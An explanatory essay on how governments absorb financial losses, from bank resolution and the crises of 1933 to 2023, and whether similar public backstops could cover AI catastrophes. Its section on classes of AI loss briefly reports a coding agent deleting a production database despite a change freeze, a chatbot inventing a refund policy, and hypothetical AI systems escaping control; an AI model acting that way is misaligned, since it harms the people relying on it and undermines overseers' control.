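# Public Backstops for Financial Crises and AI Catastrophes

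## What does it mean for the state to absorb a loss?

A public backstop is a commitment by a government or central bank, stated or implied, to absorb losses beyond what private parties can bear. The best-known examples protect banks. Central banks have lent to banks in panics since the nineteenth century, and the United States has insured bank deposits through the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) since 1933. In severe crises, governments have also guaranteed banks' debts and bought their shares. People usually call this a bailout, meaning the use of public money or guarantees to keep a failing firm, or its creditors, from bearing its losses.

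Insurers, lawyers and AI researchers now ask whether a government could do something similar for harm caused by AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe government as society's insurer of last resort, which pays for losses that private insurers cannot or will not cover. Their co-authors come from insurers, universities and AI companies, and Trout works for a firm that underwrites AI risk. Whether the description fits an AI catastrophe depends on what it means to absorb a loss. This is easiest to see in a bank, because the law fixes in advance who loses first.

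### Who loses first when a bank fails

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, mostly loans, and owes its depositors 90. The remaining 10 is equity, what shareholders would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. If some borrowers default and the loans lose 15 in value, the bank has 85 but still owes 90.

Shareholders lose first, and here they lose their entire investment, which covers 10 of the 15. The other 5 has to fall on someone the bank owes money to. The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* sets out the legal order of payment in a failed US bank. After the costs of winding up the bank and any claims backed by collateral, depositors are paid first, then general creditors, then subordinated creditors (lenders who agreed to rank behind the others), and finally shareholders. No group receives anything until the group ahead of it has been paid in full, so losses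 fall in the reverse order.

In the example, depositors are the only creditors, so the loss of 5 falls on them, and deposit insurance determines which of them bear it. The FDIC covers $250,000 per depositor, per bank, per category of account. Suppose 60 of the 90 in deposits is within that limit and 30 is above it. The FDIC pays the insured depositors their 60 and takes over their claim on the bank. It then shares the remaining assets with the uninsured depositors in proportion to their claims, so each recovers 85/90, or about 94 cents on the dollar. The insurance fund loses 5 × 60/90, roughly 3.3, and the uninsured depositors lose the other 1.7.

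The insurance fund would have lost nothing if the same bank had owed 80 to depositors and 10 to bondholders. Its 85 would have covered every deposit and left 5 for the bondholders, who would have lost half their money.

The fund's money comes mainly from premiums that banks pay every quarter, so the loss absorber (whoever bears a loss in the end) at this stage is the rest of the banking industry. Most failures go no further. When Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank failed in August 2026, the expected cost to the fund was $5.5 million, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*. The fund held $153.9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the FDIC, and the FDIC (2026) announced that its reserves had reached 1.48% of insured deposits by the second quarter of 2026. Those reserves can easily cover a run of small failures but are far too small to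 cover a collapse of the whole system.

If the fund runs low, the FDIC can raise premiums. In 2008, when the fund stood at $45 billion and commentators were warning of a taxpayer bailout, the FDIC replied that its power to charge banks put the capital of the entire industry, then $1.3 trillion, behind the fund. But a crisis bad enough to empty the fund also reduces the capital of the banks that would have to refill it. If premiums aren't enough, the FDIC may borrow up to $100 billion at any one time from the Treasury under the U.S. Code's *Borrowing authority* section. Taxpayers lose nothing on this loan if the industry can repay it out of later premiums.

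Sometimes the industry cannot cover the full cost. In the savings and loan crisis of 1985 to 1995, 1,043 savings institutions failed, costing the industry $29 billion and taxpayers $124 billion, according to figures that Carpenter and Contino (2023) cite in *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*.

Governments can also change who bears a loss in the middle of a crisis. The FDIC must normally close a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. In March 2023 the Treasury Secretary invoked an exception for systemic risk, and the FDIC guaranteed all deposits at two failed banks, including those above the insurance limit. In the example, such a decision would move the loss of 1.7 from the uninsured depositors to the fund.

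Congress had tried to limit this sort of discretion after the 2008 crisis, at least for large financial firms whose failure is handled under a special regime. In 2011 the Journal of Accountancy reported the FDIC's assurance that taxpayers would never cover such a firm's losses. Trout and colleagues doubt that any government can make such a promise credible, because everyone expects it to rescue a critical sector in a crisis. The events of 2023 only partly support them. The government did widen its protection quickly, but the estimated cost fell on the industry's fund.

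### Lending, guarantees and capital

A government or central bank has three main tools for helping a bank in trouble. It can lend to the bank, guarantee the bank's debts, or inject capital by buying new shares. The right choice depends on whether the bank is illiquid or insolvent. An illiquid bank cannot pay what it owes today even though its assets exceed its debts, while an insolvent bank has debts that exceed its assets.

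An illiquid bank can become insolvent within hours. Suppose that the bank in the example, before its loss, holds its assets of 100 as 10 in cash and 90 in loans that borrowers will repay over many years. It is solvent. A rumour spreads, and depositors ask for 60 by the evening. The bank pays out its 10 in cash and must sell loans to raise the other 50. Buyers know it is desperate and offer 80 cents on the dollar, so it has to sell loans worth 62.5. It loses 12.5 on the sale, which is more than its equity of 10, and ends the day insolvent, with loans of 27.5 against deposits of 30.

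*The lender of last resort of the 21st century* (Freixas and Parigi, 2008) traces this weakness to the basic business of banks, which use short-term debts to finance long-term assets that outsiders find hard to value. A central bank can break the sequence by lending the 50 itself and taking the bank's loans as collateral. This makes it the lender of last resort.

The classical rule for such lending comes from the nineteenth-century English writers Henry Thornton and Walter Bagehot. The central bank should lend to sound banks that are temporarily short of cash, at penalty rates and on good collateral, as an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond summarises it. Ideally, announcing that it will lend is enough, since depositors who are sure they can get their cash have little reason to demand it. If all goes well, the bank repays and the central bank absorbs no loss.

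The rule assumes that somebody can tell an illiquid bank from an insolvent one, which is often hard. Whelan (2025), in *Liquidity and Solvency*, points out that outsiders struggle to judge how many of a bank's borrowers will repay, and that an insolvent bank may still publish accounts showing positive capital. Other banks are outsiders too, so a solvent bank may find no lender if they cannot tell that it is solvent. This weakens an old objection, held by some economists, that a central bank need not act as lender of last resort because other banks in a well-developed financial market will lend to any solvent bank.

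The three tools have different effects on the bank that really has lost 15. The table covers the case where the old shareholders have already lost their stake and the state receives all the new shares it pays for.

| Action | Assets | Debts | Equity | Who bears the missing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 90 | −5 | Uninsured depositors and the insurance fund |
| Central bank lends 10 | 95 | 100 | −5 | Uninsured depositors and the insurance fund |
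| State guarantees all deposits | 85 | 90 | −5 | The state |
| State buys new shares for 10 | 95 | 90 | 5 | The state, whose shares are worth 5 |

The loan brings in 10 of cash and 10 of new debt, so the gap does not change. The loan can even hurt depositors who are slow to react. If the borrowed 10 goes to people who withdraw early, and the central bank holds 10 of the bank's assets as collateral, only 75 of assets remain to cover the other 80 of deposits.

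A guarantee costs nothing on the day a government gives it. If the bank is solvent, the guarantee may never cost anything, because it removes creditors' reason to run. This bank is insolvent, so the guarantor will owe 5 when it closes. Uncertainty about whether a bank is solvent helps explain why officials find the decision difficult. In October 2008 the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury spent about ten days debating how to respond to frozen credit markets. A guarantee of bank debt was entirely new to the FDIC, according to the agency's history of the crisis.

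Buying shares is the only one of the three that makes the bank solvent again, because the state pays 10 for shares worth 5 and bears the loss.

### Absorbing a loss and undoing it

None of these tools brings back the original 15. If the bank lent the money to build flats that nobody wants, the labour and concrete have already been used, whoever ends up paying for them. Absorbing a loss means bearing it in someone else's place, which doesn't undo the harm.

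Bank rescues tend to hide the difference between undoing a loss and transferring it, because a depositor's harm consists almost entirely of missing money. Repaying her undoes the harm to her, but for the country as a whole it moves the loss from one group of people to another.

Moving a loss can still do a lot of good, since a loss that nobody absorbs tends to cause further losses. A firm whose account is frozen misses its payroll, and its workers miss their rent. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 give some idea of how large these further losses can be. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of about $150 billion in total losses, in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion for property and $14 billion for loss of life. Most of the rest came from fear and halted activity, and insurers made it worse by suddenly withdrawing coverage.

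Money could rebuild the property, and a public commitment to pay could prevent some of the later damage. The $14 billion, however, is a monetary value placed on deaths. A family that receives its share has support it would otherwise lack, but the payment does not bring back the person who died.

### Four classes of AI loss

Trout and colleagues sort AI catastrophes mainly by size. They think losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They classify larger risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon, as "societal-scale" and think governments would have to supply most of the money to cover them. They put extinction in a separate category because they think no institution can insure against it.

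Size is the natural yardstick for an insurer with limited capital. For a public backstop it matters at least as much whether money can replace what people have lost, and whether anyone is left to pay. On that basis AI-related losses fall into four classes:

1. The financial failure of AI companies and their lenders.
2. Bounded damage to property, data and business, possibly correlated, meaning that it strikes many parties at once from one cause.
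3. Mass death in a society that survives and still has a working government.
4. Extinction, or permanent loss of control over AI systems.

Class 1 is a financial crisis with a new kind of borrower. Trout and colleagues cite projections of AI infrastructure spending of about $400 billion a year, and warnings from the International Monetary Fund and the Federal Reserve that the boom could endanger growth. If the boom collapsed, the shareholders of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) would lose money first, followed by their lenders. All three tools in the table would be available, though a government might not use them.

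Class 2 already has small examples. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up, and a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. Insurers can in principle cover such mishaps. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on long-standing criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses occur at random and that the largest possible loss is limited.

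Correlated losses are the harder problem. By the figure Trout and colleagues use, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Pooling gives little protection when every member of the pool suffers a loss at the same time. Even so, money can replace most of what such an event destroys.

In class 3, the loss is no longer mainly financial. The cause might be mass-casualty misuse, in which people use AI to kill many others, for instance with a biological weapon. Or it might be loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) counts both among the threats large enough to trigger an emergency response from government. A working state could pay for hospitals, support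 survivors and keep firms from failing, but it would absorb only the financial part of the loss, and the larger part would stay with the dead and their families.

In Class 4, the payer is also gone, or remains but no longer decides anything. Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring lesser risks correlated with extinction may help control the risk of extinction. Their argument supports insurance as prevention, and it would hold even if nobody could collect on the worst outcome.

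The borders between the classes are not sharp. If an AI agent escapes control and disables a company's servers for a week, the loss belongs in class 2. If the agent kills thousands before engineers shut it down, the loss belongs in class 3, and if nobody can ever shut it down, the loss belongs in class 4.

Class 2 damage could also set off a class 1 crisis. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with around $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI and investors pull out. The estimate is rough because it relies on scenarios for large cyberattacks, but the mechanism is plausible.

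The argument is that finance had a last absorber, a government or central bank that could still bear losses after shareholders, creditors and the industry's own fund had borne what they could. There may be no last absorber for mass death (class 3) or for extinction or permanent loss of control (class 4).

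## How did governments end the financial crises of 1933 to 2023?

People who disagree about what a rescue cost are often counting different things. A government or central bank may commit a large amount, pay out only part of it, and later recover most of what it paid. Its net cost is the amount it never recovers. In 2008, these figures differed by hundreds of billions of dollars for a single programme. In every episode from 1933 to 2023, some people bore losses that no government covered.

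### 1933: the bank holiday

In February 1933 the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit was close to failing, and the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to protect it. The closure frightened depositors elsewhere. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) records that cash held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, about a third, in the four weeks to 8 March. By 4 March every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals. The Federal Reserve had to hold gold worth 40% of the notes it issued, and the New York Reserve Bank's gold had fallen to 24%, which limited what it could lend.

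President Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933 and closed all the country's banks from 6 March. On 9 March, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which had two provisions that mattered most for depositors. The Federal Reserve could now issue notes backed by a bank's ordinary assets instead of gold. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency, could now put capital into banks by buying preferred shares, which pay dividends ahead of ordinary shares. In a radio address on 12 March, Roosevelt said that only sound banks would reopen and that they would have the cash to meet withdrawals.

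It is a little puzzling that people believed Roosevelt, since nobody could have examined thousands of banks in a week. Silber argues that they did so because the Act in effect guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks, although its text contained no such promise. These banks could turn their assets into cash without limit, so they could not run out of cash. The directors of the New York Reserve Bank noted in their minutes that the Reserve Banks had become "in effect guarantors" of deposits, and they worried about the losses this might bring. Roosevelt reassured them in a telegram that he would ask Congress to cover any such losses. The federal government was therefore the final loss absorber, though the public did not know about Roosevelt's promise.

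The banks began to reopen on 13 March, and people queued to put their money back. By the end of the month, two-thirds of the extra cash had returned. The Dow Jones index rose 15.34% on 15 March, its largest one-day gain. The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore give the bank holiday little credit for the recovery in share prices, which they attribute to the falling dollar and Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation. Silber replies that they overlook the jump on 15 March. He seems right about the bank runs, since the cash came back within weeks, but one day's trading cannot show why the wider economy recovered.

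Depositors at banks that stayed shut fared worse. When the government's licensing programme ended on 12 April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed.

The guarantee cost little because depositors who believed in it did not use it. Bankers soon said they would need little of the new currency. The RFC received shares in return for its money, so it lost less than it invested. Federal deposit insurance, which Roosevelt had opposed, began on 1 January 1934 with a limit of $2,500 per account. Unlike the promise of March 1933, it did not fully cover large depositors. Even so, bank suspensions fell from an average of 1,699 a year in 1930–32 to 45 a year in 1934–40.

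### The savings and loan collapse

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term, fixed-rate mortgage loans. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent, with assets of $220 billion, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

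In the savings and loan crisis, the authorities first let insolvent thrifts stay open. Congress and state legislatures loosened the rules so that thrifts could try to grow out of their losses, and regulators accepted lower capital and accounting that made thrifts look healthier. Anna Gelpern's legal paper *Silicon Rhymes with Savings and Loan (and It's a Ratchet)* describes thrifts putting money into wind farms, junk bonds and Nevada brothels. Deposit insurance made the delay possible because insured depositors had no reason to run, so nothing forced the authorities to close an insolvent thrift.

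The thrifts' federal insurer also became insolvent in 1986, when its equity fell from $4.6 billion to minus $6.3 billion (Curry and Shibut, *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*). By the end of that year, thrifts with 47% of the industry's assets were insolvent or had almost no capital left. Congress first tried to make the industry refill the insurance fund through bonds, but these raised $8.2 billion, which was far too little. In 1989 Congress abolished the insurer and created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), which closed failed thrifts, paid their insured depositors and sold their assets.

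Officials misjudged the losses of the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC). Most projections before the 1989 law were between $30 billion and $50 billion, but by June 1991 the official range was $100 billion to $160 billion. Congress approved funding four times, for a total of $105.1 billion. The RTC received $91.3 billion of this and lost $82.7 billion.

Adding the losses on earlier failures and some tax breaks for buyers of failed thrifts brings the full cost to $152.9 billion. Taxpayers bore 81% of that, and the industry paid the rest. Some published figures were as high as $500 billion, partly because certain analysts included as much as 40 years of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut compare this to buying a $100,000 house with a 30-year mortgage at 10%. The buyer pays more than $300,000 over the years, but the house still cost $100,000, because a dollar paid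 decades later is worth much less today.

No depositor lost federally insured money. Shareholders lost their stakes, thousands of employees lost their jobs, and uninsured depositors took losses. Gelpern also lists seven states where deposit insurance funds without federal backing failed.

### 2007–09

House prices fell, mortgage borrowers defaulted, and investors stopped lending to any firm that might be holding the losses. The largest of these firms, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, were private companies, but investors widely assumed the government would back them. Together they bore the credit risk on more than $5 trillion of mortgages. In 2008 the government took control of both and agreed to buy enough preferred shares to keep their net worth from falling below zero.

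In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury used it mostly to buy shares, first in banks and then in firms such as the insurer AIG, rather than the bad loans its name suggests. The table uses figures for the two largest rescues collected by Deborah Lucas, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The last column is her preferred measure of cost, from Lucas (2019), in *The financial crisis bailouts*.

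| Rescue | Committed | Paid out | Net result in cash | Cost by Lucas's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $445 billion | $187 billion | Gain of $58 billion by 2014 | $311 billion |
| TARP | $700 billion | $439 billion | Loss of about $30 billion | $90 billion |

Lucas can put the cost of a rescue that made a profit at $311 billion because she measures the market value of what the government gave, minus the market value of what it received, at about the time of the rescue. By the end of 2008, TARP had paid out $248 billion. The Congressional Budget Office judged that this had cost $64 billion, because the shares and other claims the Treasury received were worth only $184 billion. Lucas applied the same rate of loss to another $100 billion that she expected the Treasury to pay, which brings the total cost of TARP to roughly $90 billion.

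The shares later recovered, but the Treasury did not know in 2008 that they would, and a private investor would have demanded a much better price for taking the risk. If house prices had kept falling, taxpayers would have borne the loss when they could least afford it. Counting only the cash that came back ignores that risk.

By this measure the American bailouts cost a total of $498 billion. Besides the amounts in the table, Lucas counts $60 billion for the Federal Housing Administration, which charged too little to guarantee mortgages and attracted little notice. She also counts $21 billion for the Federal Reserve, $10 billion for the FDIC's wider guarantees and $6 billion for a fund that supported small banks. *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas, 2019), the published version of the study, puts the total at about 3.5% of GDP. Popular figures were very different. ProPublica counted a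 profit of $97 billion on TARP, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while a Forbes writer put the government's total commitment at $16.8 trillion.

The $498 billion estimate depends on valuations from a period of market turmoil and on the view that governments should price risk as private investors do. If the state can carry risk more cheaply than investors, the cost was lower. Lucas's approach is still better than the cash tally for judging whether a rescue was worth its cost, because officials have to decide before they know how things turn out.

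Her earlier work also suggests that backstops are hard to price in good times. In 2006 she and a co-author estimated that the implied guarantee of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would cost the government about $8 billion over ten years. A bailout looked unlikely then, and the one that came was far more severe than most outcomes their model had predicted.

The Federal Reserve put trillions of dollars at risk at a cost of only $21 billion, partly because many of its loans were short-term and had ample collateral. For some of the riskier loans, TARP money would absorb the first losses, which moved part of the central bank's risk to the Treasury. By the Treasury's count, the two institutions committed $182 billion to AIG and eventually recovered $22.7 billion more than they paid out, although TARP's own share of the rescue lost money.

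Investors treat money market funds like bank accounts, though the funds are uninsured. After one large fund lost money on the debt of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that failed in September 2008, the Treasury guaranteed existing balances in any fund that paid a fee. The Treasury collected about $1.2 billion in fees and made no payouts before the guarantee expired a year later.

The rescues mainly benefited the rescued firms' unsecured creditors, above all holders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac debt, including foreign governments. Lucas points out that this contradicts the common belief that bailouts mostly helped shareholders. The ordinary shareholders of those two companies lost almost everything. Struggling homeowners got much less help than creditors, since lenders reduced relatively few mortgage debts.

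### March 2020

When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, investors rushed to sell their holdings for cash, even US Treasury bonds, which people normally buy in a panic. Companies found it hard to borrow. The Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of government bonds, reopened several of its lending programmes from 2008, and announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Congress set aside $454 billion so that the Treasury could absorb losses on this emergency lending.

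The corporate bond programme is an extreme case of a commitment that was hardly used. The Federal Reserve said it could buy up to $750 billion, but it bought about $14 billion. Companies could borrow again well before its first purchases in May, because investors expected there to be a buyer.

Banks held up this time. In *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, Laeven and Valencia (2026) credit the stronger capital rules that followed 2008, along with quick support from governments and central banks and some flexibility from supervisors. It is hard to say how much each contributed because they all operated at once.

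The final public cost is hard to determine because governments aided financial markets while giving far more aid to households and firms. Some of that aid was in loan guarantees, whose cost may appear years later. Lucas (2024) argues in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* that governments continue to under-report the cost of such commitments. Bond purchases could not prevent the losses of workers in closed businesses. US employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020, although many of those jobs came back quickly and unemployment benefits replaced part of the lost pay.

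### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which fell in value when interest rates rose. About 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of all deposits, and the authorities closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank in New York failed that weekend.

Metrick and Schmelzing (2023), in *The March 2023 Bank Interventions in Long-Run Context*, estimate that the systemic risk exception extended protection at the two banks to about $228 billion of uninsured deposits, or 0.9% of GDP. The loss was much smaller than this guarantee. An early estimate that Gelpern cites put the cost of Silicon Valley Bank to the insurance fund at about $20 billion. The law requires the FDIC to recover such a loss from other banks, which can pass it on to their customers.

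The Federal Reserve also opened the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against their bonds, which it valued at face value even if their market price was lower. A bank with losses on its bonds could therefore raise cash without selling them. By 23 March this programme and the Federal Reserve's ordinary emergency lending had supplied $297 billion.

Shareholders and some creditors of the failed banks lost everything. Some depositors also lost money, because they had sold their deposits to investors at half price before the government announced that it would protect deposits in full. A third bank, First Republic, received $30 billion in deposits from eleven large banks but still failed on 1 May.

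In the same month, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost its customers' confidence. The Swiss National Bank pledged up to 200 billion francs in emergency loans, about 26% of GDP, and lent 168 billion. The government arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses on some of Credit Suisse's assets. Holders of its AT1 bonds, a type of debt designed to absorb losses when a bank is in trouble, received nothing. Shareholders received something from UBS, although they would usually take losses before bondholders. Laeven and Valencia record no public spending on restructuring the bank.

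### The long record

Five episodes, most of them American, are a small and unusual sample. Two databases cover many more. In *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space*, Metrick and Schmelzing (2021) catalogue 1,946 interventions in 143 countries, beginning with Roman aid to debtors in the year 33. They started from four existing lists of banking crises, which together contain 456 episodes, and searched historical sources for what the authorities did in each. They also found 455 episodes in which authorities intervened but none of the lists recorded a crisis, and they call these "candidate" crises. Some may be real crises that earlier researchers missed, and others may be crises that an intervention prevented.

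Emergency lending is the most common response, at 29% of all interventions. Guarantees account for 16% and capital injections for 15%. Before 1945, lending and rule changes, such as bank holidays, together made up more than half of interventions in every period. Since 2000, capital injections alone have made up more than a quarter. The earliest guarantee in the database dates from 1299, when Barcelona promised to protect depositors at several merchant banks.

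Metrick and Schmelzing's counts include plans that the authorities announced but never carried out, as well as measures in which the state bears no loss, such as suspending withdrawals or forcing creditors to take losses. The counts therefore measure how often governments acted, but not how often they paid.

Laeven and Valencia are more selective, listing 164 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. An episode normally qualifies if a banking system shows serious distress and the authorities take at least three of six major measures, among them nationalisation, large guarantees and heavy central bank lending. Severe enough losses can also qualify an episode on their own. In the median crisis, governments spent 6.7% of GDP on rescuing banks in high-income countries and 7.5% elsewhere, before any recoveries. The savings and loan collapse, which they class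 as borderline, cost 3.7% of GDP, and the US crisis that began in 2007 cost 4.5%. In Ireland and Iceland the cost was 37.6%.

The events of March 2023 in the United States and Switzerland tested what such records can predict. Writing that month, Metrick and Schmelzing found 57 past episodes that combined emergency lending with deposit guarantees. The standard lists class 45 of them (79%) as systemic crises, compared with 52% of all episodes in the database. Metrick and Schmelzing concluded that a systemic crisis was probably already under way. Three years later, Laeven and Valencia did not classify the events as a systemic crisis in either country. US lending peaked at about 1% of bank liabilities, well below their 5% threshold. Swiss lending reached 4.5%, so a slightly lower threshold would have helped the Swiss case qualify. Laeven and Valencia think that early action stopped the US runs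 from spreading.

### Did crises end when the state absorbed losses?

The historical record gives this idea some support, but the databases cannot prove it. Governments act when things are at their worst, so conditions will often improve afterwards whatever they do. Laeven and Valencia also use interventions to decide what counts as a crisis, which leaves few crises without intervention for comparison. Economies lost less output after the candidate crises, which could serve as a comparison, but those may have been smaller shocks.

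A private rescue can also work. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous debts, lost most of its capital in 1998. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that the fund's creditors would all sell at once, so it brought them together to arrange a rescue. Fourteen banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion for a 90% stake in the fund, without public money. The creditors were few enough to negotiate together and could afford the loss. The state still played a part, as the Federal Reserve also cut interest rates three times that autumn.

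Cyprus went further in making private parties pay. In March 2013 it closed its banks for more than a week, then restricted withdrawals for over a year. At the Bank of Cyprus, the authorities converted 47.5% of each deposit above €100,000 into shares. This was a bail-in, in which creditors bear losses that taxpayers might otherwise have borne. The banking system survived. Large depositors bore much of the losses, but the state also spent 18% of GDP. Cyprus shows that the state doesn't have to absorb all the losses, though it doesn't show that a country can do without public money.

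Lebanon is closer to a case in which nobody could absorb the losses. Its banks shut in October 2019 and then froze deposits. IMF staff later estimated the financial system's losses at about $70 billion, more than three times the country's annual GDP. Over the four years from 2019, output fell short of its earlier trend by a total of 133.5% of one year's GDP, one of the largest shortfalls in Laeven and Valencia's database. Other shocks, including the pandemic, hit Lebanon in the same period, so the banking crisis explains only part of the shortfall.

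The answer also depends on what counts as the end of a crisis. The bank runs of 1933 and 2023 stopped within days or weeks of a credible promise. Laeven and Valencia consider a crisis over only once output and bank lending are both growing and keep growing for at least two years. They date the end of the US crisis to 2011, although the largest rescues came in autumn 2008. Absorbing losses seems to have ended the panic much sooner than it ended the slump.

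Laeven and Valencia estimate that US output from 2007 to 2010 fell short of its earlier trend by a total of 30% of one year's GDP. The median loss in their database is almost 32% for high-income countries and 10.8% for poorer ones. Metrick and Schmelzing use a similar measure over five years and cover a much longer history. They find that after the crises on the standard lists, output per person fell short of trend by a total of 12.7% of a year's GDP on average. The loss was 17.6% when compared with ordinary years, in which growth tended to beat the trend.

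Some of this output would have disappeared anyway, because the shocks that break banks also damage the rest of the economy, and the trend before a crisis may reflect a boom that could not last. The losses could also have been larger without the rescues. Lucas says this is probably the dominant view among academic economists, though some would have let more firms fail so that creditors paid more.

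Still, the US shortfall was more than eight times the 3.5% of GDP that Lucas estimates for the direct cost of the bailouts. The two figures measure different things, because the shortfall is output that was never produced and the bailout cost is mostly a transfer. The US lost more than 8 million jobs between the start of 2008 and early 2010, and unemployment reached 10%. Unemployment benefits replaced some of the lost wages, but workers and their families bore most of the rest.

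## Why can a state bear losses that private firms cannot?

A state has little wealth of its own. When it pays for a bank's losses, the money comes from taxpayers, from lenders whom taxpayers will later repay, or from everyone who holds the currency. Many of these people are also depositors, shareholders and policyholders, so it isn't obvious why they can bear a loss through the state that they could not bear through private firms. Economists have given four main answers. A state can make a promise that stops a panic, lend when nobody else will, commit the income of future taxpayers, and spread a loss over a whole population.

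### Promises that stop a run

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of bank runs, which helps explain why the guarantee of March 1933 cost so little. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model with a small example.

A hundred people each have $1 to invest. The investment pays $2 if held until a late date, but only $1 if cashed in early. Twenty-five people will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. People who invest alone get $1 if they need the money early and $2 if they can wait.

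A bank can offer them something better, which is in effect insurance. It collects the $100, invests it, and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 who need money withdraw early, the bank pays out $32 and has $68 still invested. This grows to $136, which gives the 75 patient depositors about $1.81 each. The average payment is lower than if everyone had invested alone ($1.68 instead of $1.75), but cautious people will accept that in return for more money when they need it most.

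However, the bank has now promised $128 to people who could all ask for it early, and its investments would fetch only $100. A patient depositor therefore has to guess what the others will do. If a fraction *f* of all depositors withdraw early, each person who waits receives

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*)

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
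| 60 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

The payment for waiting falls to $1.28 when *f* is 56.25%. A patient depositor who expects more withdrawals than that does better to withdraw too, even if the bank's investments are sound. Depositors' expectations are therefore self-fulfilling, whether they expect calm or a run. Diamond points out that a false newspaper story could start a run even among readers who know it is false, if they expect other people to act on it.

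If all 100 depositors run, the bank can pay the first 78 and has almost nothing for the other 22. The depositors receive $100 in total instead of the $168 they could have had. The other $68 is never produced, because the bank had to end its investments early. A state that prevents the run therefore prevents a real loss rather than shifting it to someone else.

Suppose the state guarantees both payments, however many people withdraw. Patient depositors now have no reason to withdraw early, so only the 25 impatient ones do, the bank keeps its promises, and the state pays nothing. A private insurer would struggle to offer the same guarantee, because it would need to hold $28 in reserve to cover a full run and could not put that money into productive investments. A state can offer the guarantee without a reserve and raise the $28 if a run happens, because it can tax people who never agreed to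 contribute, including depositors who have just withdrawn.

A bank could also defend itself by refusing to pay anyone after the first 25. American banks often did this before deposit insurance. It works well if everyone knows how many people will need money early, but if the number varies, the bank will sometimes turn away people who really need it.

Diamond and Dybvig deliberately left the possibility of failed investments out of their model to isolate the panic. They expected that a guarantee for banks with risky loans would have to come with regulation. They contrast their account with an older one from the economist Irving Fisher, in which depositors run because the bank's assets have already lost value. If Fisher is right about a particular run, a guarantee can stop it, but somebody still has to cover the loss. Real runs often fit both accounts. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had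 large losses on its bonds and depositors who were watching one another.

The number of countries with deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 paper, according to the Cato Institute's critical essay *Modeling the Legend, or, the Trouble with Diamond and Dybvig*.

### Lending in a panic

Bagehot, who edited *The Economist*, made his case for central bank lending in *Lombard Street* (1873). The Bank of England was then a private company that held the country's main reserve of cash. Some of its directors thought it could protect itself in a panic by refusing to lend. Bagehot replied that other banks kept their money at the Bank of England and would withdraw it if the Bank left them to fail. He added that the Bank could not raise cash by selling its securities, because buyers would need loans to pay for them and the Bank was the only remaining lender.

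He therefore wanted the Bank to lend freely, under two rules:

1. It should charge a very high interest rate, and raise the rate early. This discourages people from borrowing just in case, which makes the reserve last longer.
2. At that rate it should lend on all good banking securities, as much as the public asks for. If it turns away someone with good security, the news spreads within the hour and makes the panic worse.

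A "good" security here means one that is good in ordinary times. In a panic, people may refuse railway bonds that every banker accepted a month earlier, and the lending is meant to make such bonds usable again. Bagehot did not ask the Bank to make loans that would lose money in the end. He thought it could safely refuse bad securities because unsound borrowers were a "feeble minority" whose failure would not worsen the panic.

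That last assumption matters because if most borrowers are insolvent, the central bank must either follow the rule and let most of them fail, or lend to them anyway and take losses.

The Bank's own reserve was also limited. In May 1866, just before the failure of Overend and Gurney, the most trusted private finance house in England, it held £5.8 million. Over the next few days the Bank lent £13 million, exhausted its reserve and needed the government's help. An 1844 act limited how many banknotes the Bank could issue against securities instead of gold, and the government suspended that limit in each of the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866. So the Bank could lend without limit only because the state was willing to let it create more money. English creditors accepted the notes because the law made them valid for paying any debt, though Bagehot noted an exception for payments to foreigners.

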